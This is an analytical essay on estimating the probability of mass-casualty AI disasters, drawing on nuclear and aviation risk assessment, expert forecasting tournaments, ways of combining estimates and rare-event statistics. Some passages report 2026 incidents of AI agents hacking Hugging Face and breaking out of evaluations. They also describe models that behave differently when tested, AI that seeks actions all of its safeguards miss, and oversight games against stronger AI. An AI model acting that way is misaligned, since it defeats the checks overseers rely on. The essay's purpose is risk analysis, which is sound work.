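The main problem was Boeing's assumption about the pilots, rather than its figure for how often the sensor failed. Boeing had not tested this judgement about human behaviour against the confusion of a real cockpit, yet used it to set how strict the rest of the calculation had to be. (The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, which is an auditing problem.) After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

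### What makes these numbers checkable

Pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough to leave records. An inspector who doubts that a type of generator fails to start 1 time in 100 can check the records of thousands of attempted starts across many plants. The records stay relevant because the design stays fixed, and a manufacturer that changes a certified aircraft has to show that the change is safe. If the parts altered themselves every few weeks, last year's failure rates would be a poor guide to this year's.

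Near-misses provide evidence about the later steps. When a reactor loses two of its three protections against a meltdown, nobody is hurt, but NRC analysts can calculate how likely a meltdown was at that point. If such events happen far more often than a plant's risk assessment implies, the assessment is wrong, and regulators can learn this without waiting for a disaster.

Estimates can eventually be checked against actual disasters. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered major core melts, a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the NRC's reference value. The comparison is crude, because three of the five melted in one accident at Fukushima and the Chernobyl reactor had a design that American regulators would not have accepted. But it can still reveal an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100,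 which is the size of the disagreement in the invented AI case.

### Attempts to do the same for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why engineers cannot apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI unchanged. An analyst can calculate the risk of a power grid failing by combining the known failure rates of its parts. A modern AI model has no such parts, and its behaviour may change with every update. The paper proposes that assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, trace how each could lead to harm, and record every assumption.

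They also want assessors to express likelihood in bands that span orders of magnitude, because the evidence can't support precise figures. That is sensible, but a band may not show whether a risk is within a legal limit. If the evidence supports only a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the invented law's limit falls in the middle of it.

SaferAI's method is meant to produce more precise numbers. Its analysts first estimate the harm that a type of attack would cause without AI. They then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states.

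The researchers took the figures for attacks without AI from incident data, police reports and case studies, and had a cybersecurity expert review them. Their estimates of AI's effect relied mostly on judgement. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part and were asked questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if its AI model could solve a given test problem. This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one kind of attack, ransomware aimed at small firms. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model play the parts of five cybersecurity specialists.

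When both groups estimated the same attack, they largely agreed on the probability of each step. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the other group's. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities, so they did not estimate how often a developer's safeguards would stop an attack.

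A later calculation does include safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from each success, then adjusts the total for how the developer releases the model. Part of its evidence comes from tests on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. With only 10 attempts, a score of 2 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

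The researchers calculate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. To bring the added losses below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted access. But the researchers assumed the figures for how much each kind of restricted access reduces exposure, and their baseline of $500 billion in annual losses without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total is also of very little use for estimating the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crime, and many small thefts in a year can have the same expected harm as a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

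A biological attack is closer to what the ban is meant to prevent, but there is much less evidence about it. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. A model that is excellent at planning may therefore not add much risk. Suppose that planning succeeds half the time and delivery 1 time in 100. Perfect help with planning would only double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because delivery would be as hard as before. But an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage. If each of three independent ways works 1 time in 10, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so an analyst who considered only one would underestimate the risk.

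For cyberattacks, analysts can compare all three main inputs with some kind of record. Anterola and colleagues conclude that analysts cannot do this for any of the three inputs for sophisticated biological attacks, because there are almost no modern attempts to count, nobody has observed a complete success, and the death toll is hypothetical. They therefore decline to calculate a total. Experts can still estimate a number for each stage, and a computer can combine the numbers correctly, but there are no past attacks to check the experts' estimates against.

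### The calculation behind the invented case

Suppose the developer and the reviewer use the same three-part calculation. They agree that about 10 people or groups a year will seriously try to use the model for a mass-casualty attack, and that an attempt that gets the model's help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 or more people. They disagree about how often the model's safeguards will fail to stop an attempt.

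- Developer: 10 attempts × 0.001 chance that safeguards fail × 0.001 chance of mass death = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year.
- Reviewer: 10 attempts × 0.1 chance that safeguards fail × 0.001 chance of mass death = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 per year.

With the other two inputs fixed, the result equals the legal limit if the safeguards fail 1 time in 100. The law therefore effectively requires safeguards that stop at least 99% of serious attempts, and the only dispute is whether this model's safeguards do.

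Both figures could come from the same test. Suppose the safeguards let through 1 dangerous request in 1,000. The developer might enter 0.001 in the calculation. But an attacker who is refused can rephrase and try again, and over 100 independent tries the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which is almost exactly the reviewer's figure. The reviewer would be right in this case, because the calculation should use the chance that the safeguards fail at least once during an attacker's whole campaign.

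The inputs that nobody disputes may be wrong too. Both sides assume that 10 groups a year make serious attempts, but neither has measured the number. If it is 100, the calculated risk reaches the legal limit even with the developer's own figure for the safeguards.

When estimates are uncertain, an AI law would have to specify whether its limit applies to the mean or the median. The official who was 90% confident in the developer's figure took the mean, or weighted average, and got an overall estimate slightly above the limit. The median, or middle, estimate would have been the developer's 1 in 100,000, well within the limit. If the law didn't specify which to use, the developer could report the median and the reviewer the mean, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The NRC chose the mean for its safety goals.

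### Dangers that nobody has listed

Every path in that calculation begins with a person who wants to cause harm, but the law covers any event the system causes, including one in which the AI acts against its operators. If misuse contributes 1 in 100,000, all the other paths together can contribute at most 9 in 100,000 before the model becomes illegal. Someone who thinks the chance of a lethal loss of control is higher than that should consider the model illegal, even if they accept all of the developer's figures for misuse.

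Risk analysts account for paths they have not identified by adding an allowance called a leak term. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot have included every path, but they set this term to zero to keep their first models simple. This matters little when the purpose is to find which step of a cyberattack most needs a better defence. But if the calculation decided whether an AI model is legal, setting the term to zero would amount to claiming that no unidentified path could lead to 1,000 deaths.

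Choosing a better value is hard because an AI system, unlike a pump in a nuclear reactor, might search for and find a way around its safeguards that no analyst had considered. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same action 1 time in a million. But an AI system might look for an action that all three miss, and multiplying their failure rates would then give almost no information about the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Nuclear regulators faced a milder form of this problem with human saboteurs, and the NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

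Some researchers want companies to calculate the risk of losing control anyway. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, calls the probability that powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. According to a story that the paper calls apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test because the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate the constant, and that it was not enough for them to feel good about their systems. A published calculation would be easier to examine than the gut feelings experts report in surveys.

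Tegmark and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between a weaker AI system that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They measured how often the supervisor won in simple games, including one in which it had to find a flaw hidden in computer code, and how that rate changed as the gap in ability grew. They suggest that the same method could be used in more realistic settings to estimate the Compton constant. They also note that this risk accumulates each time people take it, just as a yearly risk accumulates over a decade.

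The method replaces some guesses with measurements, but the measurements come from games. The physicists of the 1940s were in a stronger position because they could compare the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. The laws governing both would be the same in the test as in the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable law that connects a supervisor's record in a coding game with its chance of controlling a system more capable than any yet built.

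Simulations of dangerous behaviour have the same limitation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a test of whether a score based on early warning signs predicts later failures. The researchers put 13 models through five simulated scenarios in each area of risk, with 20 variations of every scenario, and compared each model's score with how often it failed. This could show which models deserve most concern. But in 20 runs the lowest observable failure rate above zero is 1 in 20, and a failure in a simulation is not a disaster, so the invented law's calculation cannot use either the score or the failure rate as a probability of mass death.

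Some harms have causes too indirect for any of these tests. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of advanced models setting off an international arms race that makes war more likely. An analyst could describe that path, but would struggle to estimate the probability of any step or decide how much of the resulting risk to attribute to one model.

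Near-misses may offer the best hope of improving these estimates, and some involving AI have now occurred. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) catalogues incidents from 2026, most of them during evaluations, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the publication of a software package by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Analysts can use such a catalogue to find paths to disaster that they had left out. To calculate a frequency, they would also need to know how many comparable runs ended without an incident. To apply the invented law, they would then need the probability that an escaped system goes on to kill 1,000 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the evidence still insufficient to determine reliably how the abilities and tendencies of today's models would translate into a future risk of losing control.

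## Why experts' estimates differ and what evidence could narrow the gap

When no records exist for a step in the calculation, such as an escaped AI system going on to kill 1,000 people, an analyst can only ask experts for estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. The criticism is fair, but a regulator who rejected all expert judgement would have to leave several steps of the calculation blank.

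### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure the disagreement in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related subjects. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for reasons that helped others forecast better.

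Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute's staff, reports the median answers. Here, "catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
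| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters', and their estimate of extinction by 2030 was 200 times as high. Careful people can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred, as the developer and the reviewer do in the invented case. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them initially put the chance at 21.9%, according to a member of the institute's staff in the discussion below *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

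The specialists may not have been typical of their field. Only about 30 of them answered the AI questions. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also point out that about 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They add that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

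Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing it methodically, and that people do this more freely when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. In support of this, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Some participants blamed the format instead. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and having forgotten the details by then.

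### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more conversation. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes how 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, spent eight weeks examining the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. However, half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI, not to anything the sceptics said.

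The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. The institute graded each question by how far the answer was expected to shift someone's estimate. In one illustration, a concerned person whose estimate is 25% thinks a certain event has a 1 in 5 chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two must be 25%, because anyone who expected their estimate to fall should lower it immediately.

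A question that matters a great deal to one side may not matter to the other. The concerned group mostly chose questions about whether researchers would learn to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power. One of the few questions that mattered to both was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect them, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Even so, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

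Most of the gap came from beliefs about the longer term. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, such as a halving of the population, the groups gave similar answers, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. This matters for a law that sets a limit per year, because two experts could agree that AI will probably do terrible damage eventually and still disagree about whether deploying a given model this year is legal.

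The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general. Neither laziness nor misunderstanding explains the dispute, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

### What newer panels add

These forecasts are now old, and AI has advanced faster than most of the participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers they submitted in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2050, the figures are 1% and 5%. Experts may therefore disagree about how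 dangerous AI is partly because they disagree about how quickly it will improve.

Experts and superforecasters are no longer divided over smaller disasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The invented law's threshold of 1,000 deaths is much closer to this event than to the loss of a tenth of humanity, so experts might disagree less about a disaster of that size than they did in the tournament. But the forecasts include financial disasters with no deaths, and they cover every AI system until 2050, not a single model.

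Other panels give much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again, in this case for up to three rounds. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, and 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities.

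That is about 70 times the 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that the institute's experts gave when they were not told how fast AI would progress. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or equivalent harm to rights or democracy. They also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. Their experts rated only risks in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues found that these experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, which is what a ban on AI systems that might kill many people would need them to agree on.

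*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, RAND, March 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 24 American experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions among the least promising, and they grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most measures as the rounds went on. The panel was small and answered before the laws and incidents of the following two years, but its answers suggest that even experts who agreed on the risk might not support the inspections that a ban requires.

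Regulators could also consult AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 the median was a 0.01% chance, or 1 in 10,000, that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within 12 months. That equals the invented law's limit, but the forecast covers all AI systems together and a far larger disaster than the law does. The models' forecasts also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for such a catastrophe by 2050. All four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a regulator might hesitate to rely on them to judge the danger of those companies' products.

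### Why a good track record settles little

Track records can't yet show whether the developer or the reviewer is better at forecasting mass-casualty AI disasters, because no one's forecasts of them have been proved right or wrong. The usual methods of scoring forecasts also give the two nearly the same score.

One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If a year passes without a disaster, the reviewer's forecast of 0.001 scores 0.000001 and the developer's forecast of 0.00001 scores 0.0000000001, a difference of about a millionth. If two people give the eventual winner of an election a 70% and a 60% chance, they score 0.09 and 0.16, a difference 70,000 times as large. Even with a method that used the evidence perfectly, it would take about 3,000 disaster-free years,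 or 3,000 similar models each running for a year without a disaster, to favour the developer's estimate by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour the reviewer's estimate by 100 to 1, but the ban is meant to prevent such disasters.

A regulator might instead trust people who forecast short-term questions accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested this idea on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk. The specialists did better on AI progress, however. They gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, and AI did reach that standard by then. That is a reason to take the specialists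 more seriously on how capable AI will become, but they could still be wrong about how many people it will kill.

For questions about the distant future, the tournament rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk, which would support the sceptics if the same skill helped people predict real events. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may have done better because they already knew one another's opinions.

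### How averaging can decide whether a model is legal

A regulator that can't tell which expert to believe can combine their estimates, but it first has to collect them well. Murray and colleagues asked each of their cybersecurity experts for an independent estimate with written reasons, had the group discuss the largest disagreements, and then let everyone revise without requiring agreement. The answer format also matters. Readers of the tournament report noticed that when the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than if they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among experts, but the tournament had not tested this.

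The regulator must then choose a formula to combine the two estimates. The arithmetic mean of the developer's 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer's 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, which is about five times the legal limit. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 in 10,000, exactly the limit. Since the invented law forbids only risks above the limit, the model is illegal under the arithmetic mean but legal under the geometric mean.

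Adding a third expert doesn't remove the problem. If the third estimate is 1 in 50,000, the arithmetic mean is now about 1 in 2,900, the geometric mean about 1 in 17,000, and the median 1 in 50,000. The model is illegal by the arithmetic mean but legal by the other two measures.

Each formula suits a different view of why experts disagree. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of them is probably right and nobody knows which, because it weights the deaths expected if the reviewer is right by the chance that the reviewer is right. The geometric mean makes sense if all of them are estimating the same quantity imperfectly and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying estimates are. Combining forecasts improves accuracy on ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median was considerably more accurate than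 the typical individual's forecast. But the resolved questions provide little evidence about which formula is best when the estimates are all tiny and a hundredfold apart.

The choice of mean also affects who can manipulate the result. If one alarmist on a panel of 100 answers 1% and the other 99 answer zero, the arithmetic mean is 1 in 10,000. But a single optimist who answers zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answer. This could easily happen, since a reader of the tournament data found that the lowest superforecaster estimate of extinction by 2030 was recorded as 0. For a law meant to prevent mass death, the arithmetic mean seems safer because it doesn't let a confident majority cancel a well-founded warning. Legislators should choose the formula before they see any estimates, or each side will argue for the one that gives its preferred answer.

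### Evidence that should change somebody's mind

Evidence can narrow a dispute only if the two sides expected different things, so the developer and the reviewer should write down in advance what each expects to see. They share a risk model and disagree only about the safeguards. The developer thinks the safeguards will fail against 1 in 1,000 serious attackers, while the reviewer thinks they will fail against 1 in 10. The most direct evidence on this point is failures of safeguards already in use.

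Suppose that 10 groups seriously try to misuse the model over a year of use, and that investigators identify all of them. One group gets past the safeguards but is caught before hurting anybody. The chance of exactly one success in 10 attempts is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%, using the reviewer's figure, and 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹, or 1%, using the developer's. The result is therefore about 39 times as likely if the reviewer is right, so by Bayes' rule an observer should multiply their previous odds that the reviewer is right by 39. The official who was 90% confident in the developer had odds of 9 to 1 in the developer's favour. They should now have odds of 39 to 9 in the reviewer's favour, or 81% confidence in the reviewer. Their overall estimate of the risk rises from just over 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

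If all 10 attempts fail, the official should move towards the developer's estimate, though less far. That result has a 99% chance if the developer's figure is right and a 35% chance if the reviewer's is, so the official's confidence in the reviewer falls from 10% to about 4%. The overall estimate falls to about 1 in 21,000, which makes the model legal. Ten well-documented attempts are therefore enough to change the verdict in either direction. But this assumes that investigators find every attempt. Successful attackers have the most reason to hide, so a record of known attempts may make the safeguards look better than they are.

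Near-misses further along the path to an attack can test an assumption both sides share, that an attacker who gets the model's help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. If police kept arresting people who had used the model to make a working pathogen, both sides should raise that figure. The hundredfold gap between their estimates would remain, but the developer's estimate might then exceed the limit, which would settle the legal question even though the two sides still disagreed about the size of the risk. An AI system that escapes from a test should also raise both estimates, because neither includes such a path. The developer may reply that somebody caught the system, so the controls worked. That argument is weak unless the developer had predicted how the controls would catch it.

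Trials with novices measure how much a model helps them. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which beginners attempted molecular biology laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results. Most overestimated how much the models would help. The median forecast was also too high for people working without AI. It predicted that 12% of the internet-only group would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did.

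If such a trial finds no benefit even with the safeguards switched off, the reviewer should lower their estimate the most, because weak safeguards matter little if the model provides no useful help. A large benefit should raise both estimates. It would also make it harder for the developer to defend its assumption that only 10 groups a year will make a serious attempt, since more people could then hope to succeed. But a trial covers only particular models and people, so finding little benefit for beginners does not rule out a large benefit for trained biologists, or from next year's model.

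By forecasting how intermediate events would change their estimates, experts can commit to a response before the evidence arrives. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model has since come close to meeting that condition. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, although this compares it with individuals rather than a top team. Once a model meets all the conditions, an expert who gave the 1.5% figure should either adopt it or explain what has changed. However,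 the fivefold increase is still only a judgement. Agreeing on criteria in advance stops people from changing them later, but it can't show that the criteria were right.

The question about METR from the 2023 exercise could work the same way. Some of the breakouts of 2026 resemble the demonstrations that sceptics said would affect their views, but breaking out of a test does not necessarily show that a model can copy itself and resist shutdown. The standing panel's latest estimates date from before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so its next answers should give some idea of whether such events change sceptics' minds.

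### What would remain in dispute before deployment

Some inputs to these estimates don't exist until people can use the model. Nobody can observe before release how many groups will try to misuse it, because the number depends on how useful they find it and on what they hear about others' success. Hired testers can attack the safeguards beforehand, but they can't reproduce the patience and ingenuity of everyone who may try later. A limited release would provide some of this evidence, but if the law counts that as deployment, the developer must show that the model is legal before collecting it.

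Laboratory tests also do not settle how a highly capable system would behave when it had a real opportunity to take power, especially if it can recognise a test. They do not settle how well governments and companies would respond to an attack, or whether killing large numbers of people would remain difficult for such a system. The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about all three questions.

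The underlying disagreement is about which comparison to start from. The sceptics in the 2023 exercise started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden mass death is unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of other large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Each side can give reasons for its comparison, but no evaluation of a particular model can show which one is better. If the developer and the reviewer disagree for this reason, they could accept all the same test results and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

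## What testing can show about very rare disasters

A year without a disaster does little to settle the argument between the developer and the reviewer. Statisticians can calculate how long a disaster-free record must be to show that the model is within the legal limit.

### The rule of three

If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long record without failures would be unlikely if p were high, so it is evidence that p is low. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without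 a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Under the invented law, each year the model is in use is one trial. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per year, the model would have to run for about 30,000 years without a disaster. Confirming the developer's figure of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years.

Running many copies at once does not help, because the law limits the risk from the model as a whole, and a year of operation gives only one year of evidence about that risk, however many copies run. If the developer runs a million copies, each may carry only a 1 in 10 billion chance of disaster per year. A year without a disaster would show only that the rate per copy is below 3 in a million, which still allows up to three disasters a year across all the copies.

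### Software that had to be almost perfect

Engineers faced this problem when they began using computers to control aircraft, because aviation's standard for catastrophic failures is one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate well.

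Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once 23 bugs had been removed. But finding the 23rd bug by testing would take about 340,000 years.

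Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, testers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

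Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but point out that even a very long simulation provides little evidence if it is unrealistic or if the checking program misses errors. They also wish they had put more emphasis on confidence. A claim that a system fails less than 1 time in 10,000 is never certain, so whoever makes it should also give the probability that it is true.

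Researchers at the same London centre later developed a method for doing this, called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The conservative version requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor is willing to defend. It then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer.

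If an official is 90% confident that the model's risk is no higher than the developer's 1 in 100,000, the worst case puts the remaining 10% just above the legal limit, where disaster-free years do least to rule it out. It would then take about 8,300 disaster-free years to make the official 95% confident that the model is legal. That is far fewer than 30,000, but the official had most of that confidence before the first year began. If they were 90% confident only that the risk was somewhere below the limit, no length of record would help. In the worst case, the risk would be either just below the limit or just above it, and a disaster-free record would be equally likely either way.

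### Three hundred attacks on the safeguards

Testing one step of the risk calculation takes far fewer trials than testing for the disaster itself. In the invented case, the model is legal if its safeguards fail against no more than 1 in 100 serious attackers, provided the other inputs are right. By the rule of three, 300 independent attacks without a success would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low. A large AI company could afford to hire that many attackers.

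Making the attacks independent would be much harder, because testers learn from one another and from the same published tricks. Suppose the 300 attacks were variations on 30 methods, and all the attacks using a given method succeeded or failed together. The company would then have 30 trials instead of 300, and the upper bound would be 10%. A perfect record would therefore not rule out the reviewer's figure, which is also 10%.

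Copies of an AI model are even less independent than attacks on it. Two pumps of the same design wear out at different times, but every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so a trick that defeats one copy will probably defeat them all. A million conversations without trouble, though good evidence about the situations that arose in them, are weak evidence about any other situation.

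The record also goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model. The developer must then either start counting again or argue that the update could not have made the model more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad fixes applies to these updates, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others.

Even if a model is unchanged, conditions after release may differ from those in testing. Test results predict failures in use only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. Criminals choose inputs that work, and a tester cannot take a representative sample of tricks that nobody has invented yet. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

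### Making a rare failure common

A tester can estimate how often a model fails, even when failures are rare, by using a technique called importance sampling. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, counts the failures, and then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the chance that the original model gives reply x, and q(x) the chance that the altered one does. The tester draws replies from the altered model, weights each harmful reply by p(x)/q(x) and each harmless one by zero, and averages the weights. For example, if 1 in 10 of the altered model's replies is harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original's failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With a few hundred samples from the altered model, the tester can estimate this rate as precisely as with many thousands from the original.

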